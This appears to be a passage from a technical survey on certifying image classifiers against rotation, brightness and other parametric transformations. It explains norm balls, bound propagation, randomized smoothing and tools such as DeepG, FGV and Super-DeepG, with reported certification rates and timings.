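# Certified robustness to image transformations: rotation, brightness, blur and camera motion

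## What it means to certify a model against an image transformation

Certified robustness is the study of proofs about how a machine-learning model behaves when its input changes. Such a proof, called a robustness certificate, shows that for one input, the model's output stays the same over a whole set of changed inputs, or stays within stated limits if the output is a number such as a steering angle. A certificate covers every changed input in the set, while ordinary testing covers only the ones the model is run on.

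Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and most of it deals with tiny changes to individual pixels. Images in real use change in other ways, such as when the camera tilts, the light fades or the lens drifts out of focus. Such a change can alter nearly every pixel, yet a few numbers, such as an angle or a brightness offset, are enough to describe it. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) report that an attacker can cut a strong classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8% just by picking random brightness changes of up to 40% in either direction. They tested the classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

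Aviation companies are among those who want proofs that a model is robust to such changes. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, targets a network that finds the runway while an aircraft lands. A proof can be correct without covering the lighting, camera positions and weather that a system encounters in use, and it is harder to determine whether it covers them than whether it is correct.

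### The property to prove

Write x for an image, which to the computer is a long list of pixel values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A parametric transformation T turns x into a changed image T(x, k) according to a parameter k, which may be one number or several. The parameter set K is the range of k that the certificate has to cover. If f is the classifier, the property is:

f(T(x, k)) = f(x) for every k in K.

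For rotation, k is an angle and K might be all angles from −10 to 10 degrees. A network usually computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score, so it is enough to show that the winning class's score stays above all the others for every k in K.

Testing individual angles cannot certify the model, because K is continuous. Even ten thousand tested angles leave gaps between them, and the model's prediction could change within any gap.

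The property requires only that a model's outputs agree with one another, so a model can satisfy it and still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a useless classifier that earns a certificate everywhere because it outputs the same class for every image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified. On a test with a thousand equally common classes, the constant classifier's certified accuracy is 0.1%.

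Choosing K also means assuming that the right answer stays the same across it, which no proof can check. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a certificate over a range that includes this rotation would prove that the model makes a mistake.

### Why a ball of pixel changes fits badly

The covered set is usually a norm ball, which contains all images whose pixel-by-pixel difference from x is smaller than a fixed radius. The size of this difference can be measured with several norms, including l∞ and l2. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

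Consider a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers. With three colour values per pixel it has 150,528 values. Now add 0.1 to every one of them, which makes the picture somewhat brighter and changes nothing about what it shows (ignoring values that would go above 1). The l2 distance between the two pictures is

√(150,528 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet, at this image size, of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The largest of these balls contains uniform brightness shifts of up to 3.0/388, or about 0.008, which is two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Hardly anyone would notice a shift that small, and the certificate covers it for only about one test image in eight.

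Enlarging the ball around x to include its brightened versions doesn't work. Those versions lie on a short line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions, but a ball that contains the segment also extends in every other direction, so it can include images with carefully built noise that changes the model's output. The ball then can't be certified, even if the property holds at every point of the segment. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, make the same argument for camera motion. A large enough ball might contain the resulting images, but the bounds would be too loose to prove anything.

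An l∞ certificate can be useless for rotation. If a rotation moves a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel, some pixel changes from 0 to 1, so the l∞ distance between the two images is 1. An l∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so only a constant classifier can be certified on it.

### The argument over norm balls

Researchers have long criticized using a ball of small perturbations as this set. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reviewed the usual justifications for defending against small perturbations and found no real-world case in which an attacker must keep every change imperceptible. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) adds that a ball usually represents natural changes no better than it represents attacks. It also links this to the small certified radii, because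 a ball contains many unrealistic perturbations, any of which can make the proof fail.

The fullest defence of norm balls comes from Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where "ℓp" stands for the family of norms. They address the objection that the assumed attacker is both too weak, because real attackers need not stay inside a ball, and too strong, because few attackers control every pixel. They hold that norm balls are still worthwhile as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses.

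One reason given for studying norm balls is that all other work builds on them. The rotations of an image do not form a ball around it, but we can describe a rotation by its parameters and put a ball around those. A range of angles is a ball in one dimension, whereas the pixel space has 150,528. The argument is correct, but it also shows that the mathematical methods carry over to transformations without the ball around the pixels.

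They also argue that, unlike a distance, "looks the same to a person" cannot be written as a formula. Using a second network to judge similarity would only give an attacker two networks to fool. This seems right as a defence of pixel balls against a fully general notion of similarity. The argument does not apply to parametric transformations such as a rotation or a brightness shift, because they have exact formulas. It does apply to fog or dusk, which have no simple formula. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) called for the field to move toward such changes and offered training algorithms for models of natural variation in lighting and weather.

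Their argument for certifying at all is stronger, and it applies equally to transformations. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that were tested only against known attacks, whereas a proof over a whole set of inputs rules out any successful attack within that set. Mangal and colleagues also use certified accuracy to bound performance under attack. If the true label never changes inside the balls, and images with different labels lie at least two radii apart, then accuracy under any attack within the radius is at least the certified accuracy, up to the sampling error of a finite test set.

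Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class, so an image that someone has already manipulated can have one too. They worry that the word "guarantee" produces "security theater". Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate at the time of use is not an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. The two claims are compatible because the theorem assumes a limit on how far the attacker moved the image. If the attacker moved it by less than the certified radius, the original lies inside the ball around the received image, and the model gives both the same label. An attacker who moved it further can place it deep inside the wrong class, where it can still have a large certified radius. The guarantee therefore depends on whether attackers are really held to the limit.

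Suppose a system receives y = T(x, k), an image already changed by an unknown k, and certifies y. This certificate covers the clean image x only if some allowed transformation turns y back into x. A brightness shift can be reversed this way as long as no pixel value hits 0 or 1. Blur and rotation on a pixel grid cannot, because both discard detail. A certificate for clean test images therefore does not automatically give a system a check it can run on images from its camera.

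Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is still protection, but argue that users who expect a blanket guarantee may neglect other safeguards. The worry that attackers will exploit this false confidence matters less when someone has knocked a camera askew, because there is no attacker, but users can still misunderstand what the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues note that traditional norm-ball certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or translations, and a reader who sees only the phrase "certifiably robust" cannot know that.

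### Bound propagation

Two techniques produce nearly all the important certificates for image transformations. The first, bound propagation, starts from the input set and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the values in each layer of the network, ending with the class scores. The certificate holds if the lower limit on the correct class's lead over every other class is above zero.

The simplest limits are intervals. A layer computes weighted sums Wz + b of the previous layer's values z. If z lies between l and u, then the smallest possible sum combines positive weights with lower limits and negative weights with upper limits:

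lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the cost at about that of running the network normally. The weakness is that intervals lose track of which values move together. Take two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4 and a brightness offset k between −0.1 and 0.1. A unit in the network subtracts the second pixel from the first. Since both pixels shift by the same k, the difference is always exactly 0.1. Intervals put the first pixel in [0.4, 0.6] and the second in [0.3, 0.5], and hence the difference anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3.

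Linear bounds fix this by keeping k in the expressions. They bound each value above and below by functions of the form a·k + b. In the example, the pixels are 0.5 + k and 0.4 + k, so the k cancels and the bound is exact. Intervals are the special case where both slopes are zero. Under rotation, pixel values do not follow straight lines in k, so a method such as DeepG must first find lines that enclose them.

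Then comes the nonlinear step. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the limits on its input z are both positive or both negative, ReLU acts as a straight line and nothing is lost. If l is below zero and u is above, the function has a kink inside the range, and the verifier encloses it in a triangle:

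output ≥ 0, output ≥ z, output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With the loose interval from the example, l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, the triangle permits an output as high as 0.075 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. This slack accumulates from layer to layer. The exact linear bound avoids it here because there is no kink to enclose.

Keeping the full triangle requires solving an optimization problem, which takes hours to days for one small image on a typical network, according to the *SoK* survey by Li and colleagues. Faster methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly keep only one of the two lower lines, so they can compute bounds layer by layer with matrix multiplication. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared triangle-based certificates with exact answers on handwritten digits. The certificates were very loose for networks trained normally or on adversarial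 examples, but much tighter for networks trained to be certifiable. When an ordinary network fails certification, the cause may therefore be loose bounds rather than a weakness in the model.

If an incomplete verifier reports success, the property holds, but if it reports failure, the property may still hold. A complete verifier always determines whether the property holds, given enough time. The leading approach is branch-and-bound, which computes bounds and, if they are inconclusive, picks a ReLU whose input z can fall on either side of zero, treats the cases z < 0 and z ≥ 0 separately, and repeats. The verification problem is NP-complete, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units.

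For transformations, a verifier can split the parameter range, such as a range of rotation angles, which takes far less computation than splitting the pixel intervals. Halving a range of angles ten times gives 1,024 pieces, each with much tighter bounds. Halving every interval once in an image with 150,528 pixel values would give 2 to the power 150,528 pieces. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus observe that using more pieces is a very effective way to gain precision, and existing tools for rotation all split the range. However, even a complete verifier works on an enclosure somewhat larger than the true set of rotated images, so when it finds that the model is not robust on that enclosure, its counterexample may be an image that no rotation produces.

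How large a network these tools can handle depends heavily on how the network was trained. According to the 2023 revision of the survey by Li and colleagues, complete verification can handle around 100,000 units in networks trained to be certifiable, and about 10,000 in others. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest among such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. One benchmark used VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, on tasks that ranged from changing one pixel to changing every pixel. The vision transformers in the contest had only two or three layers and were roughly 60% accurate on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their test allowed each input value to change by 1/255.

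### Randomized smoothing

The second technique, randomized smoothing, uses only the network's outputs, not its internal structure. It replaces a classifier f with the majority vote of f's outputs on many randomly changed copies of the input. The 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

Suppose that f outputs class A on a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. Moving the image by some perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise cloud, and the share for class A may drop. The proof asks how far it could drop for the least favourable classifier consistent with p. That classifier turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). Here ‖δ‖ is the l2 size of the perturbation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution,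 the probability that a normal random number falls below a given value. The share stays above one half, and the vote unchanged, as long as

‖δ‖ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it by sampling. Suppose the model classifies all 100 noisy copies as class A, and we accept a failure probability of 0.001. If the true p were below 0.001^(1/100) ≈ 0.933, the chance of all 100 agreeing would be less than 0.001, so we take p to be at least 0.933. Since Φ⁻¹(0.933) ≈ 1.50, the certified radius is about 1.50σ.

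The radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Even when all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, it is only about 3.8σ. Reaching the 38.8 of the brightness example would require a σ of around 10, and since pixel values run from 0 to 1, that much noise would destroy the picture. A better proof based on the same class probabilities could not extend the radius, even in the brightness direction alone. Cohen and colleagues show that for every perturbation beyond their radius, some classifier with those probabilities changes its vote. In TSS, Li and colleagues instead randomize the parameter k, which lets them certify a range of k.

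Because the proof assumes nothing about f, smoothing works on networks of any size. However, the certificate applies only to the vote's prediction, so the deployed system must also run the vote. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per image to run a vote among 100 noisy copies. The vote was right for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. Computing a certificate took 110 seconds per image, with 100,000 copies.

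### Deterministic, sampled and average-case guarantees

Bound propagation gives a deterministic guarantee. If the verifier reports success, no k in K changes the output. Cohen and colleagues at Airbus set smoothing aside because it lacks such a guarantee. In practice, the guarantee depends on the software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable faults in an existing deterministic certifier. One lets an adversary who chooses a model's initial weights make the certifier pass inputs that are not robust, even after robust training. Another comes from floating-point rounding rather than a programming mistake. The organizers of the verification contest deduct 150 points for each wrong answer and award 10 for each correct one.

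Smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee that covers every perturbation inside the radius, but the guarantee relies on sampling and holds with a stated confidence. In the example, 0.001 is the chance that the random draws produced a false certificate for this image. An attacker cannot exploit that chance by searching within the certified set. Over the 500 ImageNet photographs that Cohen and colleagues certified, it allows for an average of 0.5 false certificates.

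An average-case guarantee is much weaker than a worst-case one, although the arithmetic can look identical. Suppose a plain classifier is right on an image rotated by each of 100 angles drawn at random between −10 and 10 degrees. With the same failure probability of 0.001, the classifier is right on at least 93.3% of that range, but it could be wrong on the remaining 6.7%, or 1.3 degrees. Smoothing can turn the same 0.933 into a worst-case guarantee only because it replaces the classifier with a vote over its predictions under noise with a known distribution.

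How much the difference matters depends on where k comes from. If each image has a new random angle, the average matters. But if a camera is mounted 7 degrees off and that angle falls in the bad range, every image is affected. Average-case methods do scale better. The NNV tool, an entrant in the 2025 contest, added a method based on conformal prediction to handle larger networks and inputs. The method derives error limits from a sample of held-out cases, and Kaulen and colleagues note that it provides only probabilistic guarantees.

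## Rotating an image: bounding every pixel over a range of angles

To certify a network for all rotations up to 30 degrees, a verifier first needs bounds on every pixel of the rotated image, expressed as functions of the angle. Each pixel's value follows its own curve as the angle changes, and most of the difficulty is enclosing that curve tightly without taking minutes per image.

### The curve that one pixel follows

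To rotate an image, software goes through the pixels of the new image and computes where in the original each one came from. Put the centre of the image at (0, 0). For a clockwise rotation by an angle φ, the new pixel at (x, y) takes its value from the source position

(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ).

This position usually falls between pixels, so the software interpolates. Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, averages the four surrounding pixels, giving nearer ones more weight.

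*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG and illustrated it with one pixel of a handwritten digit. The grid has its pixels at odd coordinates, two units apart, and this pixel is at (5, 1). For a rotation of 45 degrees, its source position is (2.83, 4.24), inside the square with corners (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5). This position is 91.4% of the way across the square and 62.1% of the way up, so the corner at (3, 5) gets a weight of 0.914 × 0.621 ≈ 0.57 and the other three corners share the rest. The weighted average of the four corners' pixel values is about 0.30, which is the pixel's value after the rotation.

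As the angle grows from 0 to 45 degrees, the source position moves along an arc and the pixel's value falls from nearly 1 to 0.30. The value changes smoothly while the source position stays inside one square of four pixels. Its graph can have a kink wherever the arc crosses into the next square, because the average then uses different pixels.

The curve can also be steep, since pixels far from the centre move a long way for a small change in angle. For rotated images from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA calculated that the slope is at most 29 per radian, or about 0.5 per degree. At that slope, a pixel would go from black to white within two degrees.

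A rotation certificate covers the images that the formula computes, which only approximate the photographs a tilted camera would take. The corners of a rotated image have no source in the original, so these tools normally fill them with black, whereas a camera rolled about its viewing axis would record more of the scene there. The camera would also sample the scene afresh instead of averaging existing pixels.

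### How DeepG encloses the curve

Earlier tools bounded each operation (such as the sine, the multiplication and the interpolation) one at a time, and every step loosened the bounds. DeepG treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as a single function and searches for the best straight lines below and above it.

It starts by sampling angles. For the lower line, DeepG minimizes the average gap to the sampled pixel values, on the condition that the line never rises above any of them. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard solvers handle exactly. With five sampled angles, in radians, the example gives a lower line of 1.07 − 0.90φ:

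| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Line 1.07 − 0.90φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The line touches the curve at φ = 0.1 and 0.7 and stays below it at the other samples, but it is above the curve at some angles that were not sampled. At φ = 0, the line is at 1.07, which is above the maximum pixel value. At 45 degrees (0.785 radians), it is at 0.36, while the pixel value is 0.30.

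DeepG therefore has to find out how far to lower the line. More samples cannot settle this, for the same reason that testing cannot certify a model, but a limit on the slope can. If a function changes by at most L per radian (L is called a Lipschitz constant), its value anywhere in an interval is at most its value at the midpoint plus L times half the interval's width. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that even when the function has kinks, the steepest slope between them is a valid L. Software can bound that slope with interval arithmetic, one square of pixels at a time.

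Let the violation be the amount by which the line exceeds the curve, and suppose that L = 2 for it. At φ = 0.4 the violation is −0.21, because the line is 0.21 below the curve. No angle in the range is more than 0.4 away, so the violation is at most −0.21 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.59 anywhere. Lowering the line by 0.59 would make it useless. But if we cut the range into 40 pieces and evaluate the violation at each midpoint, no angle is more than about 0.01 from a midpoint, so the violation can exceed the nearest midpoint's value by at most about 0.02. DeepG saves work by repeatedly cutting only the piece with the highest upper limit on the violation, until the uncertainty falls below a chosen tolerance.

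With a tolerance of 0.02, Balunović and colleagues obtain a violation of 0.08 for their pixel. They lower the line by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and the result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a true lower limit at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. At 45 degrees it is 0.26, below the pixel's value of 0.30. They correct the upper line the same way, by raising it.

DeepG repeats this for every pixel and passes the lines to the verifier DeepPoly. Since all the lines depend on the same φ, the verifier can cancel the variation that pixels share, as in the brightness example. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) applies the same method to individual objects that move separately within a scene.

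A verifier can certify far more images with lines than with interval limits on each pixel. Balunović and colleagues tested this on MNIST networks they had trained on transformed and adversarially altered digits. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, against 7.1% with interval limits. For shifts of up to two pixels both horizontally and vertically, it certified 77%, against 0%. They also built a version that used lines but bounded each operation separately. It certified 23% of images for scaling by up to 4%, while DeepG certified 75%. Much of the gain therefore comes from treating the transformation as one function.

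They also tested each image with 100 random transformations to help show why certification sometimes fails. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, random rotations of up to 10 degrees caused the network to misclassify 10.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly, and DeepG certified 87.8%. That leaves less than 2% undecided, so a better verifier could certify very few additional images for this network. On MNIST with scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changed together, the random search found no mistakes, yet DeepG certified only 34%. Loose bounds may well explain the gap, though 100 random tries in four dimensions could also miss mistakes.

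DeepG scaled to a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 units. It certified 91.1% of the images the network classified correctly, but only for rotations up to 2 degrees, and verification took an average of 528 seconds per image.

### Bending the lines

Two straight lines fit a strongly bent curve badly. DeepG's remedy is to split the range of angles and fit new lines on each piece. That takes a separate run of the verifier for every piece, which can be very slow with an expensive verifier. Batten and colleagues instead use several lines on each side, a method usually known as PWL, for "piecewise linear". With two lines per side, the limits are

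max(a₁φ + b₁, a₂φ + b₂) ≤ pixel value ≤ min(c₁φ + d₁, c₂φ + d₂).

Each line minimizes the gap on its own part of the range but must bound the sampled values across the whole range. The slope argument then gives the shift, as before. The enclosed region stays convex, meaning it has no dents, so the verifier can use it.

On a small convolutional network for MNIST, with rotations up to 10 degrees and no splitting, Batten and colleagues certified 20% of 50 test images with straight lines and 48% with bent ones. Bent lines also cut the average time per image from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because the tighter description let the verifier finish sooner. On a two-layer network with rotations up to 5 degrees, the gain was just two percentage points, since pixel curves are nearly straight over such a short range.

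The advantage shrinks when the range is split into pieces. On the MNIST task with rotations up to 30 degrees, cut into ten pieces, DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified images. With the verifier VENUS, straight lines reached 90.8% and bent lines 92.9%, so VENUS accounts for more than half of the improvement over DeepG. VENUS solves mixed-integer programs, which is more exact than DeepPoly but hard to scale to large networks. On a CIFAR-10 task that combined rotation and shearing, DeepG certified 54.2%, straight lines with VENUS 65.0% and bent lines with VENUS 66.0%, so VENUS accounts for nearly all of the improvement there.

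Adding more bent lines can shrink the enclosure at most to the convex hull of the curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it. If a pixel turns dark, then bright, then dark again, the hull includes many values that the pixel never takes. Splitting has no such limit. Bent lines have still proved useful beyond plane rotation, and Durand and colleagues extend them to the perspective changes that a moving camera produces.

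### Fast intervals, and networks trained to suit them

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, chose cruder bounds that a graphics processor can compute very quickly. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) splits the range of angles into many tiny pieces and gives each pixel only a lower and an upper limit on each piece. To find these limits, it puts intervals into the interpolation formula in place of numbers. An interval of angles gives an interval for the source position, which gives an interval for the weight of each neighbouring pixel.

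The weights depend on the angle and the image size but not on the pixel values, so FGV can compute them once and reuse them for a whole batch of images. It also skips weights that are exactly zero, which are typically more than 99% of the total. On MNIST with rotations up to 30 degrees, certification took 0.00045 seconds per image with FGV and 19 seconds with DeepG on the same machine.

The drawback is that FGV's bounds are loose, even in a small example from Yang and colleagues. They scale an image of three by three pixels by up to 2% in either direction. The corner pixel has the value 0.55, and the three pixels next to it have 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49. A weighted average of these four values cannot exceed 0.55, but FGV's upper bound is 0.57. This is because interval arithmetic lets every weight take its largest value at the same time, although one weight can grow only if another shrinks.

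The bounds loosen further inside the network. When a unit subtracts one pixel from another, interval bounds overestimate how much the result can vary, as in the brightness example. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such units, because they don't reduce accuracy.

Certified Geometric Training (CGT), the training method that Yang and colleagues pair with FGV, does discourage them. For each batch it draws a random angle φ and computes intervals for all angles within a small distance ν of it. It then adjusts the network to reduce

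κ × (loss on the image rotated by φ) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores over φ ± ν).

The loss is the usual penalty for wrong or unsure answers. The worst-case scores combine the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for all others, and FGV later checks these same scores. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during training. For MNIST rotations, the small range is half a degree wide, but each batch uses a new random angle, so training eventually covers the full 60 degrees.

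This explains why loose bounds can be enough. Their looseness depends on the network's weights, and CGT penalizes weights that make them loose. A network that keeps its scores apart under loose bounds is certainly robust under the true ones. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of training by changing it while keeping the verifier fixed. On CIFAR-10 with rotations up to 10 degrees, a network trained on randomly rotated images classified 83.7% of test images correctly, but FGV certified only 0.04%. With CGT, accuracy was 80.5% and FGV certified 63.2%. A general-purpose method that trains on small intervals around each pixel, without accounting for geometry, reached 62.2% accuracy, with 46.4% certified.

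On MNIST, CGT raised the certified share of images with almost no loss of accuracy. For 30-degree rotations, it matched the 99.1% accuracy of the network DeepG had used and raised the certified share from 86% to 94.2%. With scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness combined, the certified share rose from 34% to 92.6%. The DeepG figures come from 100 images, and the FGV figures come from the full test set of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 the results were closer. For 10-degree rotations, FGV with CGT certified 65% of the 100 images DeepG had used, the same share as DeepG.

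Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a network that steers a car, using images from the Udacity driving dataset. The network outputs an angle, so the certificate is a range of steering angles that holds for every rotation of the image up to 2 degrees either way. With ordinary training the certified range was 180 degrees wide, which is uninformative. With CGT it averaged 5.43 degrees, and the network's mean error on unrotated images also fell, from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees. The narrower range is much more informative, but it only limits how much a rotation can change the steering. The steering can still be wrong, and the mean error is about as large as the certified range. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, achieved a lower error of 4.85 degrees, but its certified range was 178 degrees wide.

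### DeepG on a graphics processor

CGT helps only if one can retrain the network. For an existing network, DeepG's tight linear bounds are more useful, but they are slow to compute. Super-DeepG, released by Cohen and colleagues in April 2026, is much faster because it replaces the two slow parts of DeepG with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The first slow part is the linear program for each line. Cohen and colleagues observe that the best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise raising it slightly would shrink the gap. If the line pivots on a given sample, the other samples limit how far it can turn in each direction. The average gap changes at a constant rate as the slope changes, so the best slope is at one end of the permitted range. Super-DeepG computes the best slope for each sample and keeps the best line overall. It gets the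 same answer as DeepG without calling a solver.

The other slow part is the search for the largest violation, which DeepG conducts one cut at a time. Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal intervals from the outset and evaluates all the midpoints together. For a range of width h and a tolerance ε, it needs

N ≥ L × h / (2ε).

The earlier example, with L = 2, h = 0.785 and ε = 0.02, gives N ≥ 39.3, so it needs 40 intervals. This wastes effort on parts of the curve that DeepG would have skipped, but that hardly matters on parallel hardware. Super-DeepG reuses code from PWL for the slope limit L.

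Cohen and colleagues tested each network on 100 images, with no special training for geometric certification. DeepG does not scale to TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images and rotation range | Correct before rotation | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
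| CIFAR-10, up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| TinyImageNet, up to 5° either way | 59% | 18% | – | 3.73 |

The two tools certify the same share of images as each other on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, as expected, since they compute nearly the same lines. On MNIST, both certify every correctly classified image.

The speedups of 526 and 315 times are partly due to the hardware. DeepG cannot use a graphics processor, and Cohen and colleagues ran it on an older processor and inside a software container, which they say made it slower than in the original publication. Yang and colleagues timed DeepG at 78 seconds per image for the same CIFAR-10 rotation range, also with 65% certified. Super-DeepG is about ten times as fast as that. With ten samples per line instead of a thousand, it certified the same 65% in 1.90 seconds, which would be about 41 times as fast.

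The comparison with FGV shows how much FGV depends on CGT. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, FGV certified 6% of images with pieces 0.002 degrees wide and 19% with pieces 0.0002 degrees wide. It reached 23% at 0.00002 degrees and stayed there at 0.000002 degrees, where each image took 443 seconds. In exact arithmetic the share should keep rising, because the intervals shrink towards single values. Rounding is probably the cause, since pieces this narrow approach the limit of precision of the 32-bit numbers common on graphics processors, but Cohen and colleagues do not investigate this.

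On a network trained with CGT for the same rotations, both tools certified about 63% in roughly one second. FGV needed pieces of 0.0002 degrees to do so, while Super-DeepG could use pieces about 60 times as wide. On the MNIST network trained with CGT, FGV was much faster, taking 0.002 seconds compared with 0.17 for Super-DeepG.

TinyImageNet is the hardest of the three tests. Of the 59 images classified correctly, 41 had no certificate, which left 18% of the 100 images certified. The network may be vulnerable on those 41 images, or the bounds may be too loose to certify them. The 18% compares well with certified training. The smaller of Yang and colleagues' two CGT networks for 5-degree rotations classified 26.0% of TinyImageNet images correctly, and FGV certified 13.1%. The larger one reached 32.2% and 17.4%. The networks have different designs and 100 images are a small sample, but tight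 bounds on an ordinary network gave about as many certificates with much better accuracy. The same ordinary network had more images certified against scaling (36%) and shearing (48%) by up to 2%. FGV came within a percentage point of both figures, so it is not always weak on ordinary networks.

### Why smaller pieces help more than more samples

A user of Super-DeepG can spend extra computation on more samples for fitting the lines, more midpoints for the shift, or more pieces of the angle range. Cohen and colleagues found little benefit from going beyond ten samples per line and only marginal gains from raising the number of midpoints from 250 to 25,000. Cutting the range into smaller pieces was far more effective. For MNIST rotations up to 30 degrees, 6-degree pieces certified 86% of images and 1-degree pieces certified 98%. The twelve images certified only with the smaller pieces were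 therefore robust, and the wider pieces failed to certify them because the bounds were too loose.

Samples and midpoints only improve the position of the lines. If a curve has constant curvature c over a range of width h, two parallel lines that enclose it must be at least ch²/8 apart, however well they are placed. Halving the range divides this gap by four. At a kink where the slope changes by s, the gap is up to sh/4, and halving the range halves it. Narrower pieces also help inside the network, because fewer ReLU units then have inputs that could be positive or negative, which is where the ReLU bounds lose precision.

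Smaller pieces can even take less computation, because a narrower range needs fewer midpoints for the same tolerance under the formula for N. The 6-degree setting used 10 pieces with 14,500 midpoints each, or 145,000 for every pixel. The 1-degree setting used 60 pieces with 250 each, or 15,000, along with a looser tolerance and fewer samples. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 1.14 for the 6-degree setting. PWL was more precise than Super-DeepG with 6-degree pieces, certifying 91%, but it took 28.3 seconds per image according to Batten and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL themselves, so nobody has compared the two with fine splits.

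All this works well for one parameter, but the number of pieces multiplies with each further one. Cutting one range into 60 parts gives 60 pieces. Cutting two ranges this way gives 3,600, and three gives 216,000. The piece sizes that Yang and colleagues report for FGV show the effect in practice:

| Transformation | Parameters | Pieces | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation up to 30° | 1 | 240 | 0.00045 |
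| MNIST: shift up to 2 pixels, horizontal and vertical | 2 | 6,400 | 0.0090 |
| MNIST: shear, rotation, scaling and contrast up to 2 (degrees or %), brightness up to 0.001 | 5 | 16,384 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10: scaling, rotation and contrast up to 1 (degree or %), brightness up to 0.001 | 4 | 640,000 | 2.7 |

The last two rows are manageable only because their ranges are tiny. A brightness change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and neither row splits it. Super-DeepG uses wider pieces, but each added parameter multiplies both the number of pieces and the work for each piece, since its search for the largest violation needs N midpoints along every parameter. With 250 per parameter, a shift in two directions requires 62,500 midpoints for every piece. A camera pose has six parameters, and splitting each into 60 parts would produce about 47 billion pieces.

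One way around this is to turn several parameters into one. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, run a space-filling curve through the parameter set, so that each position on the curve represents a combination of angle, scale and shift. They then search along the curve for a misclassified image. However, the method only estimates how fast the network's output can change along the curve, without proving an upper bound. It can settle on a local minimum and wrongly report that a network is robust, so its result is not a certificate in the sense that DeepG's is.

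## Brightness, contrast and blur as extra layers of the network

As an image gets brighter, each pixel's value follows a straight line, so a verifier can work on the exact set of changed images without a special algorithm for the transformation. Under rotation, each pixel's value follows its own curve, and most of DeepG's work is enclosing those curves.

### Moving the image into the network

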